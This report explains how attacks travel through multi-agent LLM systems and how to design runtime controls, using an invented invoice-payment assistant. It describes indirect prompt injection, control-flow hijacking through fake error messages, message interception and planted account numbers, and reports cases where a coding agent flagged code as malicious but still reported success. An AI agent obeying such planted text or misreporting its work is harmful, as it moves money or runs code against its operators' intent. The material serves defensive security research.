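# Using attack-path discovery to design runtime controls for multi-agent LLM systems

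## Multi-agent systems, attack paths and runtime controls

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces more text. Companies now connect these models to mailboxes, databases and payment services. Some also connect several models to one another, so that one reads incoming email, another plans the work and a third pays the bills. An outsider who gets text to the first model may set off a chain of ordinary-looking steps that ends with the last model doing something harmful. Testers can miss such a chain if they inspect the models one at a time. Security researchers search for these chains by attacking systems with permission, which they call red teaming. Engineers can use the results to decide which messages to restrict, which actions to check and what to watch for.

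### Agents and tool calls

An LLM agent is a model running in a loop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe this loop in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. The model plans how to make progress on a task, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. The software around the model, which they call the harness, turns the model's output into actions and the outcomes back into input.

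An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to run functions outside the model, such as sending mail, querying a database or making a payment. The model receives a description of each tool and writes a call, then the harness runs it and returns the result. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) count read-only calls as security-relevant too. For example, a tool that fetches mail also gives the model any text that strangers have sent.

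A multi-agent system has two or more separately addressed agents whose outputs can affect one another through messages, shared state, joint decisions or delegated tasks. This is close to the definition in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 197 works on the subject. The definition doesn't depend on the number of models, since two agents can run on the same model and a single agent can consult several without becoming a multi-agent system.

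Multi-agent LLM systems are still fairly new in business. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups. They found that as of mid-2026 few organisations deliberately connected their agents. The main exception was coding tools that start worker agents for parts of a job.

### An example: the invoice assistant

A company might use four agents to handle supplier invoices. Reader reads incoming mail. Planner takes requests from the user, such as "pay what is due this week", and hands out the work. Ledger looks up supplier records. Payer makes payments. The agents share a notes file. Eight links join these parts to each other and to the outside world.

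| From | To | What passes along the link |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Reader | Invoices and letters from anyone who knows the address |
| Reader | Planner | A summary of what has arrived |
| Reader | Notes file | Invoice details, including the account number |
| Notes file | Payer | The same details, when Payer prepares a payment |
| Planner | Payer | The task of paying a particular invoice |
| Planner | Ledger | A request to look up a supplier |
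| Ledger | Payer | The account number in the supplier's record |
| Payer | Payment | The tool call that moves the money |

Planner is the orchestrator, the agent or program that decides which agent acts next and what to ask of it. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, describe simple orchestrators that consult the agents in a fixed order, and others that use a central agent to choose the next one based on earlier agents' reports. They distinguish between data passed between agents, which is the content itself (such as the amount on an invoice), and metadata, which is the operational information used to direct the work (such as a report from Reader that an attachment would not open). Anyone who can shape the metadata can influence which agent runs next.

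The notes file is shared state, meaning information that one agent writes and another later reads. Through it, one agent can influence another without sending it a message. Reid and colleagues recount a case that involved no attacker, from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, looked for the list and created an empty file with a fitting name, and every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days while humans repeatedly told them there was no list.

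Delegated authority is permission that one party gives another to act on its behalf. The user may pay suppliers, and Payer can do so only because Planner passed that permission down. Ideally the permission narrows at each step. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a summarising agent, which should not inherit the right to change files. Often the permission widens instead. The orchestrator passes on part of the user's request, and the tool at the end receives a credential that identifies the software but not the user or the purpose. Even OAuth, the usual standard for granting one program limited access to another, expresses permissions such as "read files" without recording the task they are for.

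The example treats the user's request to Planner as trusted and has one protected rule: no payment goes to an account number that came only from incoming mail. A payment may go ahead if the same number also appears in the supplier's record or in the user's request. The rule allows this because honest invoices contain account numbers too, and refusing every number found in an email would block legitimate payments. If Reader copies a number from an email into the notes file and Payer reads it there, the number still counts as coming from the mail. To apply the rule, the system therefore needs provenance, a record of where a piece of data or an instruction came from and what influenced it.

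### Indirect prompt injection

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, so the attacker never needs access to the agent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may obey it as though it came from the recruiter.

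Database engineers faced a similar problem with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. They solved it with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the typed text apart so the database never runs the text. David C argues that no equivalent exists for LLMs. A model receives the developer's instructions and the CV as one stream and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all of it. Developers can lower the risk by marking the CV as data, training the model to give it less weight, or trying to detect suspicious passages. But the model itself has no built-in separation between instructions and data, and David C thinks the flaw may never go away entirely.

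Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, examines the same weakness by asking whose instructions should take priority. The usual ranking puts the developer first, then the operator, the user, and last the environment, meaning everything the agent reads while it works. Most agent software in effect gives text from the environment a high rank. Chu calls this "principal trust inversion" and traces every attack on tool use in a survey of 116 papers to it.

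### The confused deputy

Persuading a model to follow the wrong text does little damage unless the model, or something downstream of it, can act. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave this combination of misdirection and authority its name in computer security, using a "nearly true" story from the timesharing company Tymshare. The company's compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost.

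Every line of the compiler was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy explains that the program failed because it ran with "authority stemming from two sources", its own and the user's, and could not specify which one it was using for each file. His remedy was the capability, an object that both identifies a file and grants access to it. A user who wants debugging output must give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file has no capability for it to give.

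Payer is in the same position as Hardy's compiler, because it has the company's authority to pay and works from details that may come from a stranger. Surapani and colleagues describe almost the same attack path. In their example, a user asks an orchestrator to summarise invoices, one message contains a request for a payment, and the orchestrator passes that request to a finance agent without mentioning that the original task was read-only. They note that, unlike in Hardy's case, the deputy's decisions depend on wording and vary from run to run, authority is spread over people, agents and services, and the improper request arrives inside a document instead of as an explicit command.

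Triedman and colleagues showed that this works in practice on three open-source multi-agent frameworks: AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. The user made a harmless request that involved a malicious web page, and the attack succeeded if the system ran the attacker's code. Averaged across models, this happened 45 to 64 percent of the time. Earlier indirect injection attacks almost never succeeded against the same systems. This attack did better because the attacker's content led one agent to pass on a false status report, and the orchestrator acted on reports from trusted agents. In several runs the system found a way to execute the code even after an individual agent had refused. The models tested are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the route depends on how the frameworks pass reports between agents.

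David C calls LLMs an "inherently confusable deputy" and says no patch will fix this. Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, however, limited what the compiler could do with a bad request, without making it any better at recognizing one.

### Attack paths

An attack path is the chain of steps from attacker-controlled input, through agents, messages and stored state, to a harmful action or disclosure. The entry point is where the attacker's content first enters the system, and the sensitive action is the tool call or disclosure the defender wants to prevent. For the invoice assistant, the entry point is the mail link and the sensitive action is the payment. Yang and colleagues describe an attack path by the attacker's position, the interfaces the attack crosses, and the system-level failure that results.

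Yang and colleagues distinguish four attacker positions. An external attacker (A1) controls content or services outside the system, like a fraudster who mails in an invoice. A user-level attacker (A2) works through an authorised interface, like an employee who asks Planner to pay a friend. The example excludes this case by assuming that the user is trusted. A member attacker (A3) controls one or more of the agents, for instance by breaking into the systems of a contractor that runs Ledger. An infrastructure attacker (A4) controls a shared component, such as the server that stores the notes file. Position alone does not determine what an attacker can do, so they also ask for the attacker's capabilities and persistence, and for what the defender is protecting.

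The interfaces are the points at which influence passes from one part of the system to another.

| Interface | What happens there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Admission (I1) | Something enters the system | An email reaches Reader |
| Message transfer (I2) | One agent sends information to another | Reader sends Planner a summary |
| State propagation (I3) | Stored information affects a later step | Payer uses details that Reader saved in the notes file |
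| Authority transfer and action (I4) | An agent delegates or uses a privilege | Planner tells Payer to pay, and Payer calls the payment tool |
| Collective commitment (I5) | Several outputs become one decision | Two agents vote on whether an invoice is genuine (the assistant has no such vote) |
| Detection and intervention (I6) | The system checks or stops something | A program holds a payment for review |

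Yang and colleagues group the failures into seven families. An attack may spread beyond the agent it first reached, make agents that should be independent depend on one another, corrupt a group decision, or divert a run from its authorised goal. Private information may reach someone with no right to it, and one part of the system may starve the others of resources. In the remaining family, transitive authorization failure (R6), authority extends beyond its original purpose as agents pass it along. A payment that breaks the protected rule belongs to this family.

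Suppose a fraudster mails an invoice with a new account number and some text that reads like an instruction. Reader puts both into its summary. Planner treats the summary as a report from a fellow agent and asks Payer to pay, and Payer, which is authorized to make payments, does so. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, the path runs A1 → I1 → I2 → I4 and ends in R6, one of eight recurring kinds of path that they find in the literature. Each step looks acceptable to the agent that performs it. Only someone who follows the account number through the whole trajectory (the recorded sequence of observations, messages and tool calls in one run) can see the violation.

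Blocking Reader's message to Planner would not protect the company, because the attack could still get from Reader to Payer through the notes file. The defender needs path closure, meaning that no route from the entry point to the protected action remains open. Yang and colleagues stress that a defence can block one transition without achieving path closure.

### Runtime controls

A runtime control is a mechanism outside the model that observes, limits or blocks messages and actions while the system runs. For instance, before a payment leaves the company, a short program could compare the account number with the supplier's record and refuse the payment if they differ. A control is a reference monitor if every relevant request has to pass through it and the agents cannot alter it. Both conditions are necessary. For example, Payer could bypass a check in front of one payment function if it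 can reach the bank through another.

Developers can train a model to prioritise the user's instructions over text it finds in documents. Surapani and colleagues accept that such training measurably reduces how often models propose unauthorised actions, but they reject it as the only safeguard. It makes compliance likely but not guaranteed, nobody can verify it against every possible input, and it leaves no record of a decision for an auditor to examine. They add that training optimises a proxy for what the designers want, which is a reason to make the final decision outside the model.

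The objection about likelihood matters because an attacker can try many times. If a model resists 99 attacks in 100, an attacker who sends 100 emails, each with an independent chance of success, gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Repeated attempts do not make a comparison of two account numbers more likely to fail.

Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) survey designs that separate the model's reasoning from the power to act in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*. They write that these designs share the idea that safety improves when the system's structure enforces its boundaries instead of leaving them to instructions in a prompt. David C likewise asks designers to put more effort into fixed, non-LLM safeguards that limit what a system can do than into keeping malicious text away from the model.

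Runtime controls can act only on the information they receive. A check next to the payment tool receives an amount and an account number. Unless the system also passes along provenance, the check cannot determine whether the account number came from the user or from a stranger's email. The simple comparison above avoids this problem by accepting only the account number in the supplier's record, but it also rejects a new account number that the user supplied, which the protected rule allows.

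For this reason, testers measure a control in two ways. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal, and benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the system completes when no attack is present. A control that blocks every payment can reduce the attack success rate to zero, but it is useless because it also blocks legitimate payments. Attack success rates from different studies may not be comparable. Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluation studies, and the 13 that calculate an attack success rate themselves differ in what they count as an attempt and as a success. The rate also depends on the attacker, since a control that stops a fixed set of recorded attacks may still fail against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes the attack in response.

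## How attacks travel through messages and delegated tasks

To protect the payment, the defender needs to know which paths an attacker is likely to take. A literature review by Yang and colleagues found eight recurring paths, several of which can combine in one attack. The table gives an invented example of each, based on the invoice assistant. Its last column counts the studies the review lists as main evidence, all of which had passed peer review or had at least ten citations.

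| Path | What happens | Example | Main studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional injection (P1) | Inputs that look acceptable separately become harmful together | Half an instruction is in an email and half in its attachment, and Reader's summary joins them | 10 |
| Propagation and persistence (P2) | Malicious influence spreads between agents or stays in stored state | A false account number stays in the notes file after the user deletes the email | 11 |
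| Routing and role manipulation (P3) | The attacker changes who receives a message or a task, or what the message says | Planner sends a supplier lookup to an impostor of Ledger | 7 |
| Collective manipulation (P4) | Some members steer a group's decision | Two of three agents added to review invoices secretly agree to approve a false one | 13 |
| Steering by peers or state (P5) | Other agents or stored notes move a run away from its authorised goal | Notes left over several weeks turn "pay what is due" into "pay on arrival" | Sparse; 4 on related effects |
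| Leakage (P6) | Protected information reaches an agent or observer with no right to it | A contractor that runs Ledger learns from Planner's requests which suppliers the company will pay | 11 |
| Delegated authority (P7) | A request gains permissions as agents hand it on | Planner passes on a payment request that began in an email | 10 |
| Shared resources (P8) | An attack blocks or uses up something that other agents need | Endless lookups tie up Ledger, and Payer cannot finish any payment | Sparse; 1 |

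### Entry and propagation

Compositional injection splits an attack into pieces that look harmless on their own, which gets it past filters that read one message at a time. In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Arif, Lou and Zheng studied systems where one agent splits a user's request among specialists, such as a flight agent and a hotel agent. Their attacker tampers with a hidden template inside one specialist but does not change the model weights or the first agent. The harm appears only when that template is combined with other harmless-looking text at the compromised agent. Guard models, which screen text for signs of an attack, check each piece separately. The attack carried over to other underlying models and other ways of connecting the agents.

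Malicious text that enters a multi-agent system can copy itself. Triedman and colleagues describe an experiment by Lee and Tiwari (2024) in which self-replicating text spread between agents and led systems running GPT-4o to take harmful actions more than 80 percent of the time. A compromise can also persist in stored state. If the fraudster's account number reaches the notes file, deleting the email does not remove it, and Payer may use it a month later. Yang and colleagues found far less research on recovering from such a compromise than on how it spreads.

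### Routing and group decisions

An orchestrator often chooses a subagent by its label, such as the name of the model behind it. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, tested whether false labels could redirect work. In each of their 1,890 tasks, an orchestrator could consult four subagents, one of which had a risky goal. When the labels correctly showed which subagents belonged to the orchestrator's own model family, the orchestrator obtained a response from the risky subagent in 25.9 percent of tasks. With the labels reversed, this rose to 74.6 percent. In the paper's printed examples, however, the models behind the labels also changed, so the labels may not explain the whole increase.

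A group decision is safer only if the agents judge independently, so that an attacker has to fool most of them. Agents that share a model or a source can make the same mistake, and compromised agents can coordinate through messages that look harmless. Yang and colleagues also cite a study in which individually truthful reports led a group to a false conclusion. The guarantees in classical work on fault-tolerant agreement hold only when fewer than a third of the members are faulty, so they cover a group of seven with two bad agents but not with three.

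Evidence for steering is limited, partly because agents drift and make mistakes even without an attacker, so a change in behaviour alone doesn't show a security failure. A study must also name the goal the run was supposed to keep to and show that other agents or stored notes pushed the run past an authorised limit. Yang and colleagues found little direct evidence of steering that lasts.

### Leakage, delegated authority and shared resources

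Information can leak during a run even if the final answer reveals nothing. The AgentLeak benchmark measures leaks through agents' internal channels, and other researchers have inferred from outside how a system's agents connect. Agents that each see only permitted information may also reveal a secret when they combine it. Yang and colleagues found limited controlled evidence about one agent stealing another's tool instructions and about leaks through side channels such as timing or network traffic.

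The invoice fraud follows the delegated-authority path. Agents that create other agents add another problem because a new agent may inherit permissions or notes from a compromised parent. Removing the parent would leave the inherited permissions in place.

For shared resources, Yang and colleagues identify only one source of direct evidence, an attack called CORBA in which blocking behaviour spreads from agent to agent. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) later adds some evidence about a loop attack that applies only to systems with several agents. The attack succeeded in 83 percent of trials with GPT-5.2, 69 percent with Claude 4.5, 50 percent with GPT-5.4 and none with Claude 4.6. When it succeeded against the GPT models, the operator saw an unexplained crash and no security warning. Each model was tested in only 36 trials, but the differences are large enough that a result for one model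 is a poor guide to the result for another.

### False status reports

Triedman and colleagues call their attack with false status reports control-flow hijacking, since it takes over the choice of what the system does next.

Suppose a user asks a system to show a file's contents, and the orchestrator gives the task to a file-reading agent. An attacker has written text in the file that looks like an error message, claiming that users must run the file to read it. The file-reading agent passes this text to the orchestrator. The text looks to the orchestrator like a failed step and a fix, so the orchestrator asks a code-running agent to run the file. The orchestrator has treated the attacker's data as metadata, the information that directs the work.

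The attack can succeed even if each agent alone resists prompt injection, because no agent has to abandon its task for a command from an untrusted source. The file agent reports what it found, and the orchestrator tries to recover from an error, a behavior that makes it useful on ordinary tasks. The code agent then receives an instruction from the orchestrator, which it is supposed to obey, and nothing marks the instruction as having come from the file. Triedman and colleagues describe this as laundering the attacker's request so that it appears to be the output of a trusted agent.

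The researchers tested five configurations of the three frameworks: AutoGen with three different orchestrators, Crew AI with its default orchestrator, and MetaGPT's data-analysis system. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but Crew AI worked only with the two OpenAI models. In the main test, a web page led the system to a malicious file. For each combination, they tried three false error messages and two wordings of the user's request, with ten runs of each.

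The attack's average success rates were 45 to 64 percent, but results varied widely between models. With MetaGPT, the attack succeeded in 90 percent of runs on GPT-4o and 2 percent on Gemini 1.5 Flash. With one AutoGen configuration, it succeeded in every run on GPT-4o mini. The averages are also rough, since a plain mean of the paper's figures for each model would give 49 to 77 percent. Success also depended on the kind of input, falling to about 20 percent in AutoGen when a single web page held both the false error and the malicious code.

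One of the AutoGen orchestrators called the agents in a fixed order, so a false report could not change which agent went next. The attack still succeeded 58 percent of the time on average. Fixing the order therefore does not prevent the attack, probably because every agent in these systems can see part of what the others have reported.

As one baseline, the researchers asked the systems directly to run malicious code. Systems using GPT-4o never did, but those using the two Gemini models complied about 40 percent of the time. The evidence that the individual agents were safe is therefore stronger for OpenAI's models than for Google's.

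In the transcripts, one agent's warning or refusal did not always stop the system from running harmful code. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write anything harmful. The file agent then wrote a similar program, adding a comment that it should not be executed, and the code-running agent executed it.

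All four models date from 2024, and direct reruns on 2026 models are hard to find. Mao and colleagues provide the closest evidence on whether newer orchestrators still trust delegated reports too readily. They tested eight orchestrators, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, over 27,826 valid runs. The orchestrator acted on the risky subagent's response in 72 percent of cases on average, even when another subagent contradicted it. The rate ranged from 48 to 100 percent across the 16 combinations of orchestrator and harness.

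Unlike in the hijacking experiment, the attacker here controls one subagent's instructions or label, which is a stronger position than writing a web page. Acting on a risky response does not always end in harm. Kimi K3 acted on one in 92 percent of the contradicted cases, yet its runs had the lowest harm score among the systems tested in the same harness. With all four subagents consulted, the risk spread in 13.4 percent of tasks when a correction came before the first action and in 56.5 percent when it came afterwards.

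A six-agent test system in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) also remained vulnerable. Injection between agents succeeded 31 percent of the time, and attacks that cascade through the orchestrator succeeded 28 percent of the time.

### Rewritten messages

An attacker can also change the messages between agents without tampering with the agents themselves. Encrypting the connection does not always prevent this, because agents may communicate through an outside gateway that legitimately decrypts each message before sending it on (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026, *MIRROR*). Whoever controls the gateway can read and rewrite the messages.

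In the invoice assistant, the link from Ledger to Payer would be a good target for an attacker, who could replace the account number in Ledger's reply with the one on a fraudulent invoice. Comparing the invoice with Ledger's message would not reveal the change because the numbers would match, but comparing it with the supplier's record directly would.

He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, tested this kind of attack, which they call agent-in-the-middle. Their attacker can read and change the messages going to one victim agent, but cannot touch the other links, the agents or their tools. It knows the system's task but not how the agents connect or which models they use. The attacker uses a separate LLM to read the intercepted messages and adapt its instructions to the victim as the conversation goes on.

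The tests used two multi-agent frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, with every agent running on GPT-4o. The tasks were multiple-choice questions in biology and physics and two sets of short programming problems. The agents were connected in four ways. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next, and in a tree, lower agents report to parents. In a complete network, every agent can talk to every other, and in a random network, the links change with each task. The attacker tried either to produce a chosen result, such as a wrong answer or an unrequested function in the code, or to make the system refuse to help.

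The attack succeeded more than 40 percent of the time in every combination. Making the system refuse was generally easiest, with success above 80 percent in 23 of 32 combinations. Inserting a function into code succeeded at least 73 percent of the time, probably because the program still did what the user had asked, so the other agents had little reason to object. Changing a correct answer to a wrong one was harder, especially when agents could discuss the answer.

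The victim's position in the speaking order also mattered. In AutoGen's complete network, the attacker changed 44 percent of biology answers by intercepting messages to the second agent to speak and 95 percent by intercepting messages to the third. The later agent has more influence on the final answer, and fewer agents remain to correct its errors.

He and colleagues also attacked two systems that imitate a software company. In MetaGPT, which passes work along a chain without checking it, the attack succeeded at least 75 percent of the time whichever agent was targeted. In ChatDev, intercepting messages to the chief executive or product officer never worked, but intercepting messages to the technology officer or programmer worked 45 to 69 percent of the time. ChatDev specifies the goal and expected output of each phase, and only the technology officer and programmer take part in writing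 the code. This suggests that narrow roles can block some attack routes, but not those through the agents that produce the output.

Lun and colleagues repeated the attack on newer models while testing a defence against it. The original code was not public, so they rebuilt the method from its description. On programming tasks, the attack succeeded every time in AutoGen with Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model from April 2026, and 90 to 100 percent of the time in MetaGPT with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results on multiple-choice questions matched those of He and colleagues much less closely.

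| How the agents connect | AutoGen, He and colleagues | AutoGen, Lun and colleagues | Camel, He and colleagues | Camel, Lun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 88–93% | 20% | 77–82% | 90% |
| Tree | 41–45% | 58% | 49–52% | 1% |
| Complete | 44–51% | 84% | 68–73% | 27% |
| Random | 41–52% | 78% | 52–61% | 3% |

He et al. concluded that chains are the most vulnerable and that discussion offers some protection. Lun et al. found the reverse in AutoGen. Differences in the models, the rebuilt attack, the questions and each team's definition of success could all contribute, and Lun et al. treat their absolute rates as only indicative. Interception clearly still works on newer models, but a designer cannot rely on any particular arrangement of agents to resist it. Both teams measured wrong answers and altered code, not how often interception would lead to a sensitive action such as a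 payment.

### When interaction causes the failure

A successful attack on a multi-agent system does not prove that the interaction between agents caused the failure, because a single agent with access to both the mailbox and the payment tool might have paid the same fraudster. Restricting the reports that agents pass to one another may fix a failure that depends on those reports, but if a single agent fails just as often, the defender would do better to limit what any agent can do with the payment tool.

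Yang and colleagues distinguish four ways in which interaction can contribute to a security failure, and each needs its own comparison.

| Effect | Meaning | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The failure is about the same without the interaction | Give one agent the same task, tools and attack |
| Amplified | The failure is possible without the interaction, but the interaction makes it likelier, wider, longer-lasting or more damaging | Give one agent the same task, tools and attack, and measure the difference |
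| Composition-induced | The failure appears only when agents or steps combine | Test the parts separately, then together |
| Structurally multi-agent | The protected property exists only among several agents, such as the independence of their votes | Keep several agents and change the relation between them, for instance by cutting a link |

Suppose a single agent with all the assistant's tools pays the fraudster in 20 of 100 runs. If the four-agent assistant also pays in about 20, the weakness is inherited. If it pays in 60, interaction between the agents has amplified the weakness. If the single agent never pays but the four agents often do, the failure is composition-induced. The four agents may also pay less often than the single agent, because a second agent may catch the fraud. Yang and colleagues note that the same architecture can raise or lower the risk depending on the models, roles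 and protected property.

Few studies compare an attack on a multi-agent system with the same attack on a single agent. Of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited, 21 examined inherited or amplified effects, and only 6 of those ran a matched test with a single agent. The other 15 showed that an attack worked on a multi-agent system, but not whether it would have worked as well on one agent. An overlapping group of 36 evaluations covered attacks with no meaningful single-agent version, and only 12 of those varied the relation between agents.

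The hijacking experiment has a similar gap. Its baselines changed the attacker's text but kept the same multi-agent system. They show that false status reports work much better than older injections, but not how often the same false report would fool a single agent with the same tools. Arif, Lou and Zheng ran the comparison their claim required, testing the fragments both separately and together.

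*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) introduces MultiAgentDojo, which adapts AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for prompt injection against single agents. MultiAgentDojo divides the tools in each set of tasks among two to four subagents and adds an orchestrator that receives the user's request. This makes it easier for researchers to run corresponding tasks and attacks with one agent or several.

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) reports a matched experiment on two commercial coding tools. In Anthropic's Claude Code, an Opus 5 orchestrator used subagents running on the smaller Haiku 4.5. In OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol delegated to GPT-5.6 Terra. The only change to either product was to make the orchestrator call a subagent. The experiment compared four arrangements: the orchestrator read a store of information itself, the weaker model read it alone, the orchestrator delegated the reading to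 the weaker model, or the orchestrator delegated it to a model of its own tier. Explicit instructions planted for automated readers did not work anywhere they were tested. A different failure appeared only when the orchestrator delegated.

How to classify that failure depends on which single agent is the baseline. If the baseline is the strong orchestrator working alone, the failure is composition-induced. But if the weaker model makes the same mistake alone, the system has inherited the weakness from its subagent. Delegating to a model of the same tier as the orchestrator helps to tell whether the hand-off or the weaker model is responsible. The paper attributes the harm from delegation to the subagent being less careful than the orchestrator. A company that runs Reader on a cheap model to save money could therefore weaken the whole invoice assistant, even if Planner would have noticed the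 problem by reading the email itself.

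## Mapping possible paths from code and configuration

A defender can list many of an attacker's possible routes before running any attack. The code of a multi-agent system specifies each agent's tools, the agents it can hand work to and the files they share. Static analysis, which examines a program without running it, can combine these details into a map of routes from untrusted input to sensitive actions. Some connections appear only in configuration files. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes a scanner that reads both code and configuration, including settings for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

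### Turning a program into a graph

Ordinary static analysis follows function calls and the movement of values between variables, but these often don't show how the parts of an agent program connect. A developer may only list tools when creating an agent, or name another agent as a possible recipient of its work, and the framework makes the connection at runtime. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents an analyser that interprets these declarations. It covers 143 constructs in five Python frameworks, including LangChain, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK.

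AgentFlow's graph has a node for every agent, prompt, model, tool, memory store and control policy (such as a rule that a person must approve an email before it goes out). Three sets of edges connect the nodes.

| Graph | What an edge means | Example from the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Component dependency | One part belongs to another | The payment tool belongs to Payer |
| Control flow | An agent can start a tool or hand work to another agent | Planner can hand work to Payer |
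| Data flow | Information can pass from one part to another | Reader writes to the notes file, and Payer reads it |

If a policy protects a tool, the control-flow path runs from the agent through the policy to the tool, so the map also shows which actions need approval. The data-flow graph includes messages between agents, tool arguments and results, and anything agents write to or read from shared state.

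Reader never hands work to Payer, so a map of hand-offs alone would show no direct connection between them. AgentFlow's data-flow graph connects them through the notes file, with one edge from Reader to the file and another from the file to Payer. In a test on 60 projects, AgentFlow recovered 1,222 data-flow edges, while two older tools, Agentic Radar and Agent-Wiz, recovered none.

No analyser can tell from the code which tool a model will choose in a particular run. AgentFlow therefore includes every connection it finds that the program allows, even if the model rarely uses it.

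### Asking which tools a prompt can influence

AgentFlow searches the graph for sensitive tools that a prompt can influence. It reports a prompt *p*, an agent *a* and a tool *c* together when three conditions hold:

1. The data-flow graph has a path from *p* to *a*, through any number of steps.
2. The control-flow graph has a path from *a* to *c*, again through any number of steps.
3. The data-flow graph has a direct edge from *a* to *c*, meaning that this agent supplies the tool's arguments.

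The query starts from prompts and instructions, but the assistant's user is trusted and the danger comes from the mail, which enters as the result of a tool call. To find the invoice fraud, the defender has to add that result as a starting point. Text from an email can then reach all four agents, so each meets the first condition. Payer meets the second, and so does Planner, which can hand work to Payer. Only Payer supplies the arguments for the payment, so the query returns a single path from the mail through Payer to the payment.

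That warning is correct, but it does not list the routes. The query reports the same combination whether the mail can reach Payer by one route or ten, so a defender who wants path closure still needs the full list.

### The three routes to the payment

To list the routes, the defender can start at the mail and extend each route by every link that leaves its last stop, copying the route when there are several. The search drops any route that would return to a stop it has already visited, because two agents that reply to each other would otherwise keep it running forever. For the assistant's eight links, the search finishes in five rounds.

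| Round | Routes after this round |
|---|---|
| 1 | Mail → Reader |
| 2 | Mail → Reader → Planner |
| | Mail → Reader → Notes file |
| 3 | Mail → Reader → Planner → Payer |
| | Mail → Reader → Planner → Ledger |
| | Mail → Reader → Notes file → Payer |
| 4 | **Mail → Reader → Planner → Payer → Payment** |
| | **Mail → Reader → Notes file → Payer → Payment** |
| | Mail → Reader → Planner → Ledger → Payer |
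| 5 | **Mail → Reader → Planner → Ledger → Payer → Payment** |

The routes in bold have reached the payment. One goes through Planner, one through the notes file, and one through Planner and Ledger.

These routes give the attacker different opportunities. The false account number in the email can reach Payer unchanged through Planner or the notes file. On the route through Ledger, Payer should receive the number in the supplier's record, which the protected rule accepts. The email can still affect which supplier Ledger looks up. Because Ledger is a model, it might also repeat a number from Planner's request instead of the one in the record. The graph has the same edge from Ledger to Payer whichever number Ledger sends.

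### Attack graphs built from rules

Another method is to check whether the attacker meets the conditions for each step. Network defenders have long done this with programs such as MulVAL, which dates from 2005. MulVAL starts from facts, such as which machines can connect and which have known flaws, and applies rules of the form "if these conditions hold, the attacker gains this" to derive every attack that follows.

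*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla et al., 2025) extends MulVAL to multi-agent systems. Its facts record which agent takes the user's input, which agents can exchange messages, which model each agent uses, which published attacks work on that model and which safeguards are missing. One rule marks an agent as vulnerable to prompt injection if it takes input, its model is open to a listed attack and nothing sanitises what it receives. Another marks an agent as vulnerable to misuse of its internet access if it gets messages from an agent marked by the first rule and its own model is open to a further attack.

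A defender could write similar rules for the invoice assistant. Reader is compromised if it reads outside mail and its model follows planted instructions. Planner is misled if a compromised Reader reports to it and Planner's model trusts such reports. Payer sends the money if a misled Planner can give it tasks and nothing checks the account number. The resulting graph shows the conditions for each step, which a plain dependency graph does not.

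ATAG finds attack paths with much the same search as above and gives each a risk score. It bases the scores on a database of attack success rates, which at publication held 44 records taken from three papers and the team's own attacks. A step that needs several conditions gets the product of their scores, and a goal that the attacker can reach in several ways gets the highest score among them. Suppose Reader follows planted instructions half the time, Planner then passes them on 60 percent of the time, and Payer obeys Planner 80 percent of the time. The score for that path is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24.

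This arithmetic has several weaknesses. Most published success rates come from models tested on their own and may not hold for the same models inside a larger system. Taking the highest score also gives a goal with three equally likely routes the same risk as a goal with only one such route. Multiplication can also count the same event more than once, as in one of the team's applications, where several conditions for the final step depend on the same initial injection. This makes the attack look less likely than it is.

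ATAG also scores each agent by multiplying its number of connections by the success rate of attacks on its model. In the invoice assistant, Planner and Payer each have three connections to other agents, including the one through the notes file. If they used the same model, they would get the same score, although only Payer can move money.

The graph can contain only attacks that someone has written rules for. *An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) notes that experts have traditionally written these rules by hand, and proposes extracting them from written reports of real attacks.

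### Finding out what the tools can do

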